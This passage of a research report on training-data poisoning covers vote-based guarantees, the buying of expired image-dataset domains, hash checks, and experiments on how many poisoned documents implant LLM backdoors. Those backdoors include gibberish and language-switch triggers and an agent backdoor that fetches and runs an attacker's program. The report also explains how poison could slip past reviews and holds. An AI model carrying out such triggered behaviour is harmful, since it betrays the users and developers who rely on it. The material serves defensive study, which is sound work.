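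The worst case for the defender is that the four votes for B all come from older classifiers. Then all seven exposed classifiers voted for A, and the attacker could switch them all to B. A would still win, 13 to 11. An attack that began in May could reach eight classifiers and force a 12–12 tie, which A wins only if the fixed order favors it. In this case, the guarantee therefore covers attacks of up to seven months, or eight if the fixed order favors A.

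If the four votes for B come from the newest classifiers, the attacker gains nothing by corrupting those four. An attack with an earliness of 11 months reaches them and seven others, which again leaves A ahead 13 to 11. The guarantee rises to 11 months, or 12 if a tie goes to A.

The general theorem does the same count for any number of classifiers. For an attack with an earliness of τ months, where τ is at most k, label A is safe if for every other label B

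(older votes for A) ≥ (older votes for B) + τ

where "older" means classifiers from before the attack. If B would win a tie, A needs one more vote.

The theorem for duration repeats the count for every possible starting month, because an attack could occur at any point in the two years. An attack that began within the last seven months has lasted at most seven months, but a seven-month attack could have ended a year ago. A guarantee for duration therefore covers more attacks than a guarantee for earliness with the same number of months, and it is harder to obtain.

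Training each classifier on several months of data would make defense harder still. If each classifier uses n months, a single poisoned month reaches n classifiers, and an attack lasting τ months can reach τ + n − 1. With n = 12, one poisoned month could corrupt half of the 24 votes.

The developer can conclude from the 20–4 vote that an attack with an earliness of seven months or less didn't decide the result, even if the data already contains poison. The answer, A, could still be wrong because the classifiers are poor or because an attacker started two years ago.

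### Results on news headlines

Wang and Feizi calculated the guarantees for 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The classifiers had to predict which of 41 categories, such as politics or travel, each headline appeared under. To imitate a company that updates its model every month, they predicted each month's headlines using only data from earlier months. They tested on the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months. They didn't poison any data, since the votes alone determine how early an attack would have to start or how long it would have to last.

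With 24 classifiers, each trained on one month, the guarantees covered a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months ahead, and also against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The share is sizable relative to a low maximum, because a headline counts as protected only if the vote gets it right, and the baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, classified only 54.09% of headlines correctly. Nearly half of the test set therefore could not count as protected even without an attack.

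Using more votes from older classifiers made the guarantees much stronger and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, but the effect on accuracy may differ widely between topics. When a single classifier was trained on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel. A panel that includes two-year-old classifiers therefore probably has many that classify world news poorly.

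The proof also doesn't cover RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had already trained. RoBERTa turned each headline into a list of 768 numbers, and all 24 classifiers were small additions to it. Sharing RoBERTa saved computation, because the system had to process each headline through the large model only once. But if someone had poisoned RoBERTa's own training data, all 24 votes could have been wrong together.

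### What a hold adds to the vote

Suppose a developer trains a model today on data frozen a time T ago. An attack that began within the last T has no effect, whatever its size, because nothing posted since the freeze is in the data. If an attack began before the freeze, its earlier items are in the frozen copy, and waiting doesn't make them harmless. Someone has to find and remove them before the hold ends.

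A hold adds its length to the protection a vote provides, counting back from the day of training. If the vote withstands attacks that begin up to seven months before collection ends, and the developer then holds the data for a month, a successful attack must begin more than eight months before training. An attacker who knows about the hold can start a month sooner.

The vote could also make review during the hold more useful. An attacker who has to corrupt eight monthly classifiers must plant effective poison in eight months of data, so reviewers have more poison to find and more time to look for it. Wang and Feizi mention this as a possible benefit for methods that detect poison, but they don't test it.

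### Why the vote doesn't transfer easily to a language model

Training many headline classifiers takes little computation, but training many large language models takes a lot. Dividing the training text among 24 language models would also leave each with a small part of what a single model could learn from. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how long training and labeling take when data is split by item instead of by date. They divided 1.28 million images among up to 16 classifiers and made each one smaller to save computation. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large classifier. Labeling the 50,000 test images in batches of 128 took the 16 classifiers 119 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the large one.

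They also suggest a rule of thumb that the largest number of models a developer can use while preserving accuracy is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. Developers of large language models generally want all the good text they can get, so they probably don't have much room to divide it.

*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on separate periods, though for a different purpose, which was to build a system that wouldn't use knowledge from after the date of a question. It combined the predictions of six models, each with 480 million parameters and each trained on a different two-year slice of web text from 2013 to 2024. On eight general tests, the best combinations averaged 49.6%, while one model of the same design trained on all the text averaged 52.5%. The paper calls this gap the "curse of time-awareness".

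Faro and colleagues didn't test their system against poisoning, and its design doesn't provide Wang and Feizi's guarantee. It averages the probabilities that the models assign to the next piece of text, so one very confident poisoned model can outweigh several with low confidence. In some versions a small trained network also sets each model's weight, and poison could influence that network. Their slices follow crawl dates too, so a poisoned page that stays online could reach several of the six models.

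Generating text causes a further problem for the proof. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. A guarantee for the tenth token doesn't help if the attacker can change the second. Voting on whole answers doesn't solve this, because 24 unpoisoned models might write 24 different correct sentences, leaving none with a majority.

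Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the models vote on one token at a time, or on short phrases. They also distinguish stability, which means that a given amount of poison can't change the text at all, from validity, which means that it can't produce a particular harmful text. Validity is easier to guarantee and often closer to what users care about. If poison makes an answer about cleaning products begin with "To" instead of "You", stability has failed but nobody is worse off. Validity fails if the poison makes the answer recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

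Their largest experiment tested models that choose which software tool to use. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each group. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the system's choice. The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. The researchers say that running them in parallel would remove the delay, but a developer would then have to pay for enough hardware to run all 500 at once.

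Guarantees for ordinary conversation were much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker took a set of human preferences between answers and divided it among 20 copies of each of three small models. With basic voting, they could guarantee that one poisoned example would leave about the first six tokens of an answer unchanged. With nine poisoned examples, that guarantee covered less than one token on average, while the validity guarantee covered at least eight.

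In practice the vote worked better than these worst-case guarantees suggest. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, the attack worked up to 49% of the time on a single model but less than 6% of the time on the group of 20.

These guarantees assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, not on the dates of the attack, because Ghitu and Wicker didn't split the data by month. A developer could probably divide fine-tuning data by date and apply Wang and Feizi's count to each token. But all the copies would still start from the same base model, and neither method protects against poison in the web text used to train it.

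## Expired domains, and why waiting alone does not stop them

A hold protects a Wikipedia snapshot because editors keep correcting the live pages in the meantime. Nobody corrects a list of image links in this way, and each month of waiting gives an attacker planning split-view poisoning more expired domains to choose from.

### How much of a dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues measured the share of images hosted on expired domains in ten datasets of image links. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022 from data centers in two places, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found that it didn't exist. They later added three datasets released in 2023. Across the thirteen datasets, the share ranged from 0.09% to 6.48%.

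An attacker can't cheaply buy all of these domains, because squatters hold some of them for resale. The researchers left those out, ranked the rest by images per dollar, and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. They asked for prices on only 10,000 domains per dataset, so the figures are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
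| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

A much smaller budget would be enough. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). The group's own training experiment replaced only 1,000 images per target.

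Older datasets tend to have more expired links. By 2022, the three oldest sets, all of faces, had lost an average of about half a percent of their images per year, and CC3M about a quarter of a percent. New datasets can have expired links too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, August 30, 2022, and found that an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the data, so some of the earliest links had expired before anyone outside the project saw the list.

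### Who still downloads from old lists

Expired domains matter only if people still use the lists that contain them. To find out whether people do, Carlini and colleagues bought six available domains from each dataset, the three that had hosted the most images and three picked at random. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so the purchase changed nothing for people downloading the data. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

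The server received about six requests a second, many from search crawlers and other visitors unconnected with the datasets. The researchers therefore counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of the images the researchers controlled in that dataset, including some from all six domains, and those images had to make up at least half of its requests. For CC3M, 2,401 IP addresses requested images and only 64 met both conditions.

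CC3M still had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10. The researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in total, over a period that the paper gives as six months in one place and twelve in another. The true number is probably higher, because the count misses anyone who spread a download over several machines, as people often do with the largest lists. It also misses people who downloaded only a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose images come almost entirely from one part of LAION-5B.

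People have continued to download these lists. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets from the hosting site Hugging Face, including half a million in October 2024. These were downloads of the tables of links, and many of the people who downloaded them may never have fetched the images.

### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different pictures.

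CC3M allowed the best test because its original image files were available. Among domains with more than ten images, a comparison by visual similarity found one suspect domain, owned by a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files found two more, but both had the same owners as before. Their domain records had lapsed for a time, and the images had been re-encoded.

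LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only the summary of each image that CLIP produced when LAION built the dataset. They compared these summaries with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images differed at least slightly, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

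This is fairly good evidence that nobody had mounted a large, crude attack on CC3M. The search could have missed a careful attack, since it excluded domains with ten or fewer images each, and an attacker could have spread 1,000 bad pictures over those. In LAION-400M, the sample covered only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. The search also covered only the period before the paper made the method widely known.

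### Holding the links or holding the files

If a publisher waits three months as a precaution before releasing a finished list of links, some of the domains on it will change owners during that time.

Under the usual stages of expiry, a domain's registration can run out and the domain can go on sale within a three-month hold. *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), a post from PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, describes a renewal period of up to 45 days after a registration runs out, then 30 days in which the owner can still recover the domain for a higher fee, and then five days before anyone can register it. A domain that runs out on the first day of the hold would therefore go on sale 35 to 80 days later, and one already partway through the process would go on sale sooner. At the rates for CC3M and the face datasets, a three-month hold would put roughly another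 0.1% of the images on expired domains, although only some of those domains would be cheap.

Waiting protects against a domain sale only if the developer downloads the files first. If a developer downloads a picture on March 1, reviews that file and trains on it in June, a sale of the domain in April makes no difference.

Even then, the hold preserves only what the developer received. If a developer downloads files from a 2021 list of URLs today and stores them for a month, the stored files are still whatever the domains' current owners chose to send.

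The simplest remedy would be for the makers of a dataset to distribute the files they reviewed, but storage and copyright are obstacles. The images in DataComp's largest collection take up 450 terabytes, according to its download instructions. *Theia* (2026), a project that wrote captions for pictures of disasters and accidents, had to download the pictures from links in the Incidents1M dataset, whose makers had withheld the images because of copyright and bandwidth. Theia's program replaced each dead link with another from the list and checked that every file had arrived complete, but a poisoned picture would also pass that check.

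Privacy may be the hardest obstacle to remove. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* found credit card and passport numbers in a sample of DataComp CommonPool. It estimated that the whole collection included at least 136,000 pictures of résumés, and that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. Anyone who distributed copies would be republishing this material. Those who publish only a list of links can direct complaints elsewhere. When one person found their medical records through LAION-5B, a project member replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

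A developer who keeps a private copy of the pictures avoids republishing them, but may still store some that people have since taken off the web. A long hold makes that problem worse.

### Checking that the file is the same

If a dataset's makers publish a secure hash, such as SHA-256, of each file they reviewed, users can check that they downloaded the same file, and nobody has to redistribute it. An attacker who buys an expired domain has no practical way to make a different picture that passes this check.

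The hash has to cover the image itself. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of each link and caption, which stay the same when the image changes. The user's program also has to compute the hash before it shrinks or converts the image, because either changes the file.

The dataset's makers must compute the hashes before an attacker takes over the domain. LAION computed its image hashes in early 2023, after publishing the links, so a replacement image uploaded in between would have a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues published backup hashes for datasets where they had the original files or something close to them.

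The main drawback of a strict check is that it rejects harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the researchers' files from 2018. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million because they had changed, leaving a third of the original dataset.

Websites routinely compress, crop and resize pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. Almost all the rejected CC3M images had probably changed for reasons like these, since the search for attacks found only the squatter's advertisements. Carlini and colleagues say LAION made hash checking optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Hash checks should reject fewer images for someone who downloads soon after the dataset's makers do, which is another reason not to delay the release of a list of links.

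### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how a picture looks. Resized copies of a photograph have identical or nearly identical hashes, so a check based on them would keep many pictures that a strict check discards. COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for each image.

These fingerprints handle accidental changes well but are weak against an attacker, who can read the original's published fingerprint and slightly adjust a poisoned picture's pixels until its fingerprint is close enough to pass. Researchers have defeated several perceptual hashes this way. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would preserve more data but wouldn't meaningfully prevent poisoning.

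Their search for real attacks suggests a rule that would reject fewer images than a strict hash check, though they don't propose it as a defense. A program could accept a changed picture if the domain still had the same owner, and reject it if the domain had been sold. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, the exact comparison and the ownership check together flagged only three domains, whereas a strict hash check rejected 1.8 million images. This rule wouldn't stop someone who hacked a website without buying it, and it requires reliable information about who owns each domain.

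### Checking who controls the source

Domain registration information is often missing. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) looked up public registration records for 191 domains whose links had produced errors. Two registrations had expired and 44 were current, but for the other 145 the lookup failed or gave no expiry date. Records may be better for websites that still work, but a program that rejected every domain without a clear record could still lose a lot of good data.

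PyPI already defends against a similar problem. Software authors verify their accounts with an email address, and an attacker who buys the domain behind that address can receive password-reset messages. This happened to at least one PyPI project in 2022. PyPI now checks for expiring domains daily, querying each domain once every 30 days. When a domain enters the 30-day recovery period, PyPI stops treating its email addresses as verified and won't send password resets to them. Between early June and mid-August 2025, it withdrew verification from more than 1,800 addresses.

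The makers of an image dataset could use the same method to remove links before their domains go on sale. LAION-400M has 5.6 million domains, so checking each one every 30 days would take about two queries a second. That rate seems manageable, but someone would have to pay for the queries and keep the system running for as long as people used the list.

PyPI doesn't try to detect transfers of unexpired domains, because it assumes that both sides agreed to them. That assumption is reasonable for an email account but less reassuring for a dataset, since an attacker could buy a neglected photography site from an owner who doesn't know that its pictures are in a training set.

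People who already have the list also need to know which links have been withdrawn. The Decoder reported that LAION-5B users could find the removed links by comparing their copies with the cleaned release. But according to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organization can't act on old releases that circulate through file-sharing networks.

### Signed records, public logs and agreement between sites

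Even a list with hashes depends on the honesty of whoever supplies it. An attacker who broke into a maintainer's account could replace both the links and the hashes, and every check would pass. A digital signature makes this harder, because the attacker would also need the maintainer's private signing key.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest a public log of every link, caption and hash, modeled on the public logs of website security certificates. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same list, so a compromised maintainer couldn't send one company an altered version undetected. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small dataset of dog waste photographs, gets part of this benefit from file-sharing networks that derive a file's identifier from its hash. Altering the data changes the identifier, so researchers can state exactly which version they used.

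Other projects extend these records to the model. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed declarations of the datasets behind an AI system. It argues that SPDX, a format for listing software components, can store file hashes but has no structured way to track dataset versions. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a certificate for the training run. In its tests, the system checked only 1% of the run's transitions and detected substituted data with near-certainty at the amounts that poisoning requires. This could expose someone who swapped files after a review, but it wouldn't help if the approved files already contained an attacker's picture.

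For material with no trusted original, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. However, the rule would discard pictures that appear in only one place, including many developers might want for variety. The sites would also have to be independent, but someone who buys 20 expired domains can make them look unrelated. Matching copies of different sizes would require a similarity measure, which the attacker could try to fool.

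### What the official guidance recommends

The NSA (2025) released its guidance on AI data security on May 22, 2025, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) among the co-authors. The guidance adopts most of these ideas and treats split-view poisoning as a viable threat even from attackers with few resources. Under the guidance, dataset makers should attach a hash to every item, and users should check it at download and discard any item that fails.

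The NSA guidance also recommends that dataset makers periodically download their data again and remove or flag whatever has changed. For CC3M, this would have meant removing or flagging 1.8 million pictures within five years, far too many for people to inspect one by one, and the guidance doesn't discuss this problem.

Besides hashes, the agencies recommend that anyone who revises a dataset sign the revision, and that developers verify the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. They also recommend content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, such as a picture, that can show where the file came from and how it has been edited. Credentials can expose a forged origin, but they don't establish that the content is true.

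For general web crawls, the guidance recommends relying on agreement among many sites. It advises organizations that lack the resources to vet this data to avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists.

### Which datasets and tools use hashes now

When Carlini and colleagues began contacting dataset makers, only FaceScrub and PubFig came with cryptographic hashes of their images. Six more datasets later added SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added three datasets from 2023 to their study, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which were released without hashes even though the attack was already public.

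There is less evidence for datasets published since 2024. Re-LAION-5B, the August 2024 cleaned version of LAION-5B, includes a hash of each image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. A copy of Recap-DataComp-1B on Hugging Face has a column for SHA-256 hashes beside the links and rewritten captions. Both are revisions of earlier lists that already had hashes, so they don't show whether the makers of new lists usually provide them. Web-text corpora that include the text itself don't have the same weakness, since users receive the makers' copy.

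Most people who download these images use the program img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify SHA-256 hashes, but it is off by default. The documentation for version 1.47.0, on PyPI's *img2dataset* page, describes the check as an option for people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good. DataComp's download instructions use the same program and don't mention checking hashes, although the dataset includes them.

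The documentation's example uses MD5, an older hash function for which people can deliberately create two different files with the same hash. A website owner who expected the dataset's makers to visit could exploit this by preparing a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash. It doesn't help someone who buys an expired domain later, because they have to match a file that another person made.

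Older datasets show that publishing hashes doesn't ensure that anyone uses them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, and found only one script per dataset that could verify the files. The FaceScrub script did so automatically, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of each original file before resizing it and saves the hash with the download. If the dataset's makers published SHA-256 hashes, a developer who skipped verification but still has the files can compare the saved hashes with the published ones.

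## Training experiments on how much poison is enough

If reviewers stop 90% of poisoned documents during a hold, the attacker has to submit ten times as many. An attack that needs 0.1% of a corpus of 100 million documents would then require a million submissions instead of 100,000, and that number grows with the corpus. An attack that needs 250 documents regardless of corpus size would require 2,500, which one person with a script could submit.

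### Early results

Carlini and colleagues tested their expired-domain attack by training an image model on LAION-400M. They chose captions whose images an attacker could have controlled for $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of those images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. They left the captions unchanged, whereas earlier experiments had let the attacker rewrite them too. The model mistook a chosen picture for a chosen kind of object 60% of the time. A second version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as not safe for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The group used only one model size and one dataset, so the result doesn't show whether 1,000 images would be enough in a larger dataset.

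In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat a private prompt, and the third made it favor a brand or a false fact without a trigger. Safety training overwrote the fourth, which was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests.

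The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. That is still a million tokens, and the same percentage of a corpus of several trillion tokens would be tens of millions. But every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data always rose together. The experiment couldn't show which mattered.

### The 250-document result

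Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

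The planted behavior was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which trained on more clean text, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

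Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The attack reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a different fine-tuning backdoor, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

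The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model, the German backdoor needed 90 examples instead of 20. The poison's position in the training data also matters. In a test on Llama 3.1, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

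The finding has important limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant, and the researchers say more complex ones may need more poisoned data. Their largest dataset was far smaller than the trillions of tokens developers now use. They also didn't put the 72 models through the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

They did try a version of that training on other models with the German backdoor, teaching them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for an open model with 6.9 billion parameters the rate fell almost to zero. However, this training directly opposed the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples to counter it.

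### From 250 documents to 190,000 pages

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data, but a real attacker has to get them there through the web. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker using comment sections would succeed on about 0.13% of pages tried, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned in a late-2025 Common Crawl archive. The comments they inserted averaged 37.5 words, and 71.9% survived text extraction.

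The filters, taken from the software behind Dolma 3, removed far more. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the remaining pages. The English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three steps.

Nearly all of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, so an attacker would skip them. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of surviving extraction and filtering (0.719 × 0.055), so an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive. If a hold with review then caught nine in ten of the survivors, the attacker would have to post about 63,000.

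Other parts of the estimate overstate what an attacker could do. The estimate leaves out moderators, and in a separate count of pages with comment software, only 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account.

Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't rise significantly. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment probably has little influence on the result. Automated advertisements, another way to put text on someone else's page, failed completely because none of the more than one million advertising slots in the archive contained a text advertisement.

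Combining the 0.13% with the 250 documents is also questionable, because Graf and colleagues measured survival for short, fluent comments, while Souly and colleagues planted documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, only 1.2% of gibberish insertions survived, compared with 65.3% of claims that one brand was better than another. The 190,000 figure is therefore a rough guide to the scale of such an attack and may be far off for any particular one.

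### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text of this kind. The poison consisted of short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The models came in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the sentence the attacker would prefer.

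They then applied instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers so that it responds helpfully to requests. These examples contained no poison. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the attacker's preferred choice over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
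|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Graf and colleagues report their results by percentage of poison, but these fit Souly and colleagues' finding about absolute numbers quite well. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage, larger models trained on more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. The effect was 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger, although the larger one trained on eleven times as much clean text.

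Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The remaining effects in those two were small and didn't rise steadily with the dose, so they may be partly noise.

The poison's effect also depended on its format. The figures above are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily detect. When the researchers removed the labels and left ordinary sentences, which reviewers would be more likely to miss, the poison still strongly affected the raw models, but after tuning its effect on the two largest was close to zero.

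### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is less reassuring about later training. The researchers planted a backdoor in agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison, then taught them to act as agents in three further stages on clean data.

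One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the single-try rate was 50.9%. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% for 32 tries and 1.8% for a single try.

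Clean training hardly weakened the file-path backdoor in the largest agent. The 32-try rate was 92.0% after the first of the three stages and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

Much of this poison would also be hard for a reviewer to recognize. Documents that described the planted rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitations of an agent's conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the rule as a fact from the prose, and that later training on tool use didn't correct it.

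However, the attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. The prose version used about 500,000, or 0.1% of the corpus. The researchers also trained models with less poison, and the table shows how often the finished agents issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model and trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
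| 0.6 billion, rare string | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion, rare string | 0% | not tested | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion, rare string | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 0% | 0% | not tested | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 0% | 0% | not tested | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, file path | 0% | not tested | not tested | 92.7% |

All five attempts with 250 documents failed completely, so 250 isn't a general threshold for backdoors. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, who planted a much simpler behavior.

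The table doesn't show whether this attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. For the two smaller models, the runs with less poison also used smaller corpora. The last column averages three runs, but every other figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. With the file-path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24% to 84%. This variation may explain why 50,000 documents appear to have worked better than 500,000 with the rare string at that size.

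Nobody has tested the most successful version, the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, at any number of poisoned documents between 250 and 500,000. The value of a hold depends heavily on where in that range the attack starts to work. If the attack takes 500,000 documents and each has a 4% chance of surviving as a comment, the attacker would have to post about 13 million comments, and a review that caught 90% of the survivors would raise that to 130 million. If 2,500 documents are enough, the same review would raise the total from about 63,000 to 630,000. Success also rose with model size in the runs at 0.1%, so a larger model might need less poison than these did.

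### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer everything in German, had written the lists in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model never answered in German after this training.

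The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. With these included, the model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users'. Without clean lists, training on twenty times as many poisoned lists had led the model to answer at most 4% of Michael's questions in German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every example contains the name Michael, nothing in the data ties the hidden trait to that name in particular. When the data also includes similar requests without the name or the trait, the name predicts the trait.

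This could defeat a check in which a developer fine-tunes a small test model on the quarantined batch alone and releases the batch if the model shows no strange behavior. The 5,000 poisoned lists would have passed this check and then created a backdoor when the developer mixed them with similar clean data. A better test would use the batch mixed with the data it will join, though the developer would still need to try the right trigger.

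Partial cleaning could also backfire in a small, specialized dataset. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when every list was poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A reviewer who replaced 70% of an entirely poisoned batch with clean lists would have raised the rate from zero to that peak. This is unlikely to matter for a web crawl, where poison is always a tiny share of the data.

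Reducing the number of poisoned examples still helped. Another experiment used old-fashioned bird names to give a model a 19th-century persona. After training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, Gemma, a smaller open model, showed the persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, the figure was 7.7%. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how often the effect occurs when a model trains on the whole web.

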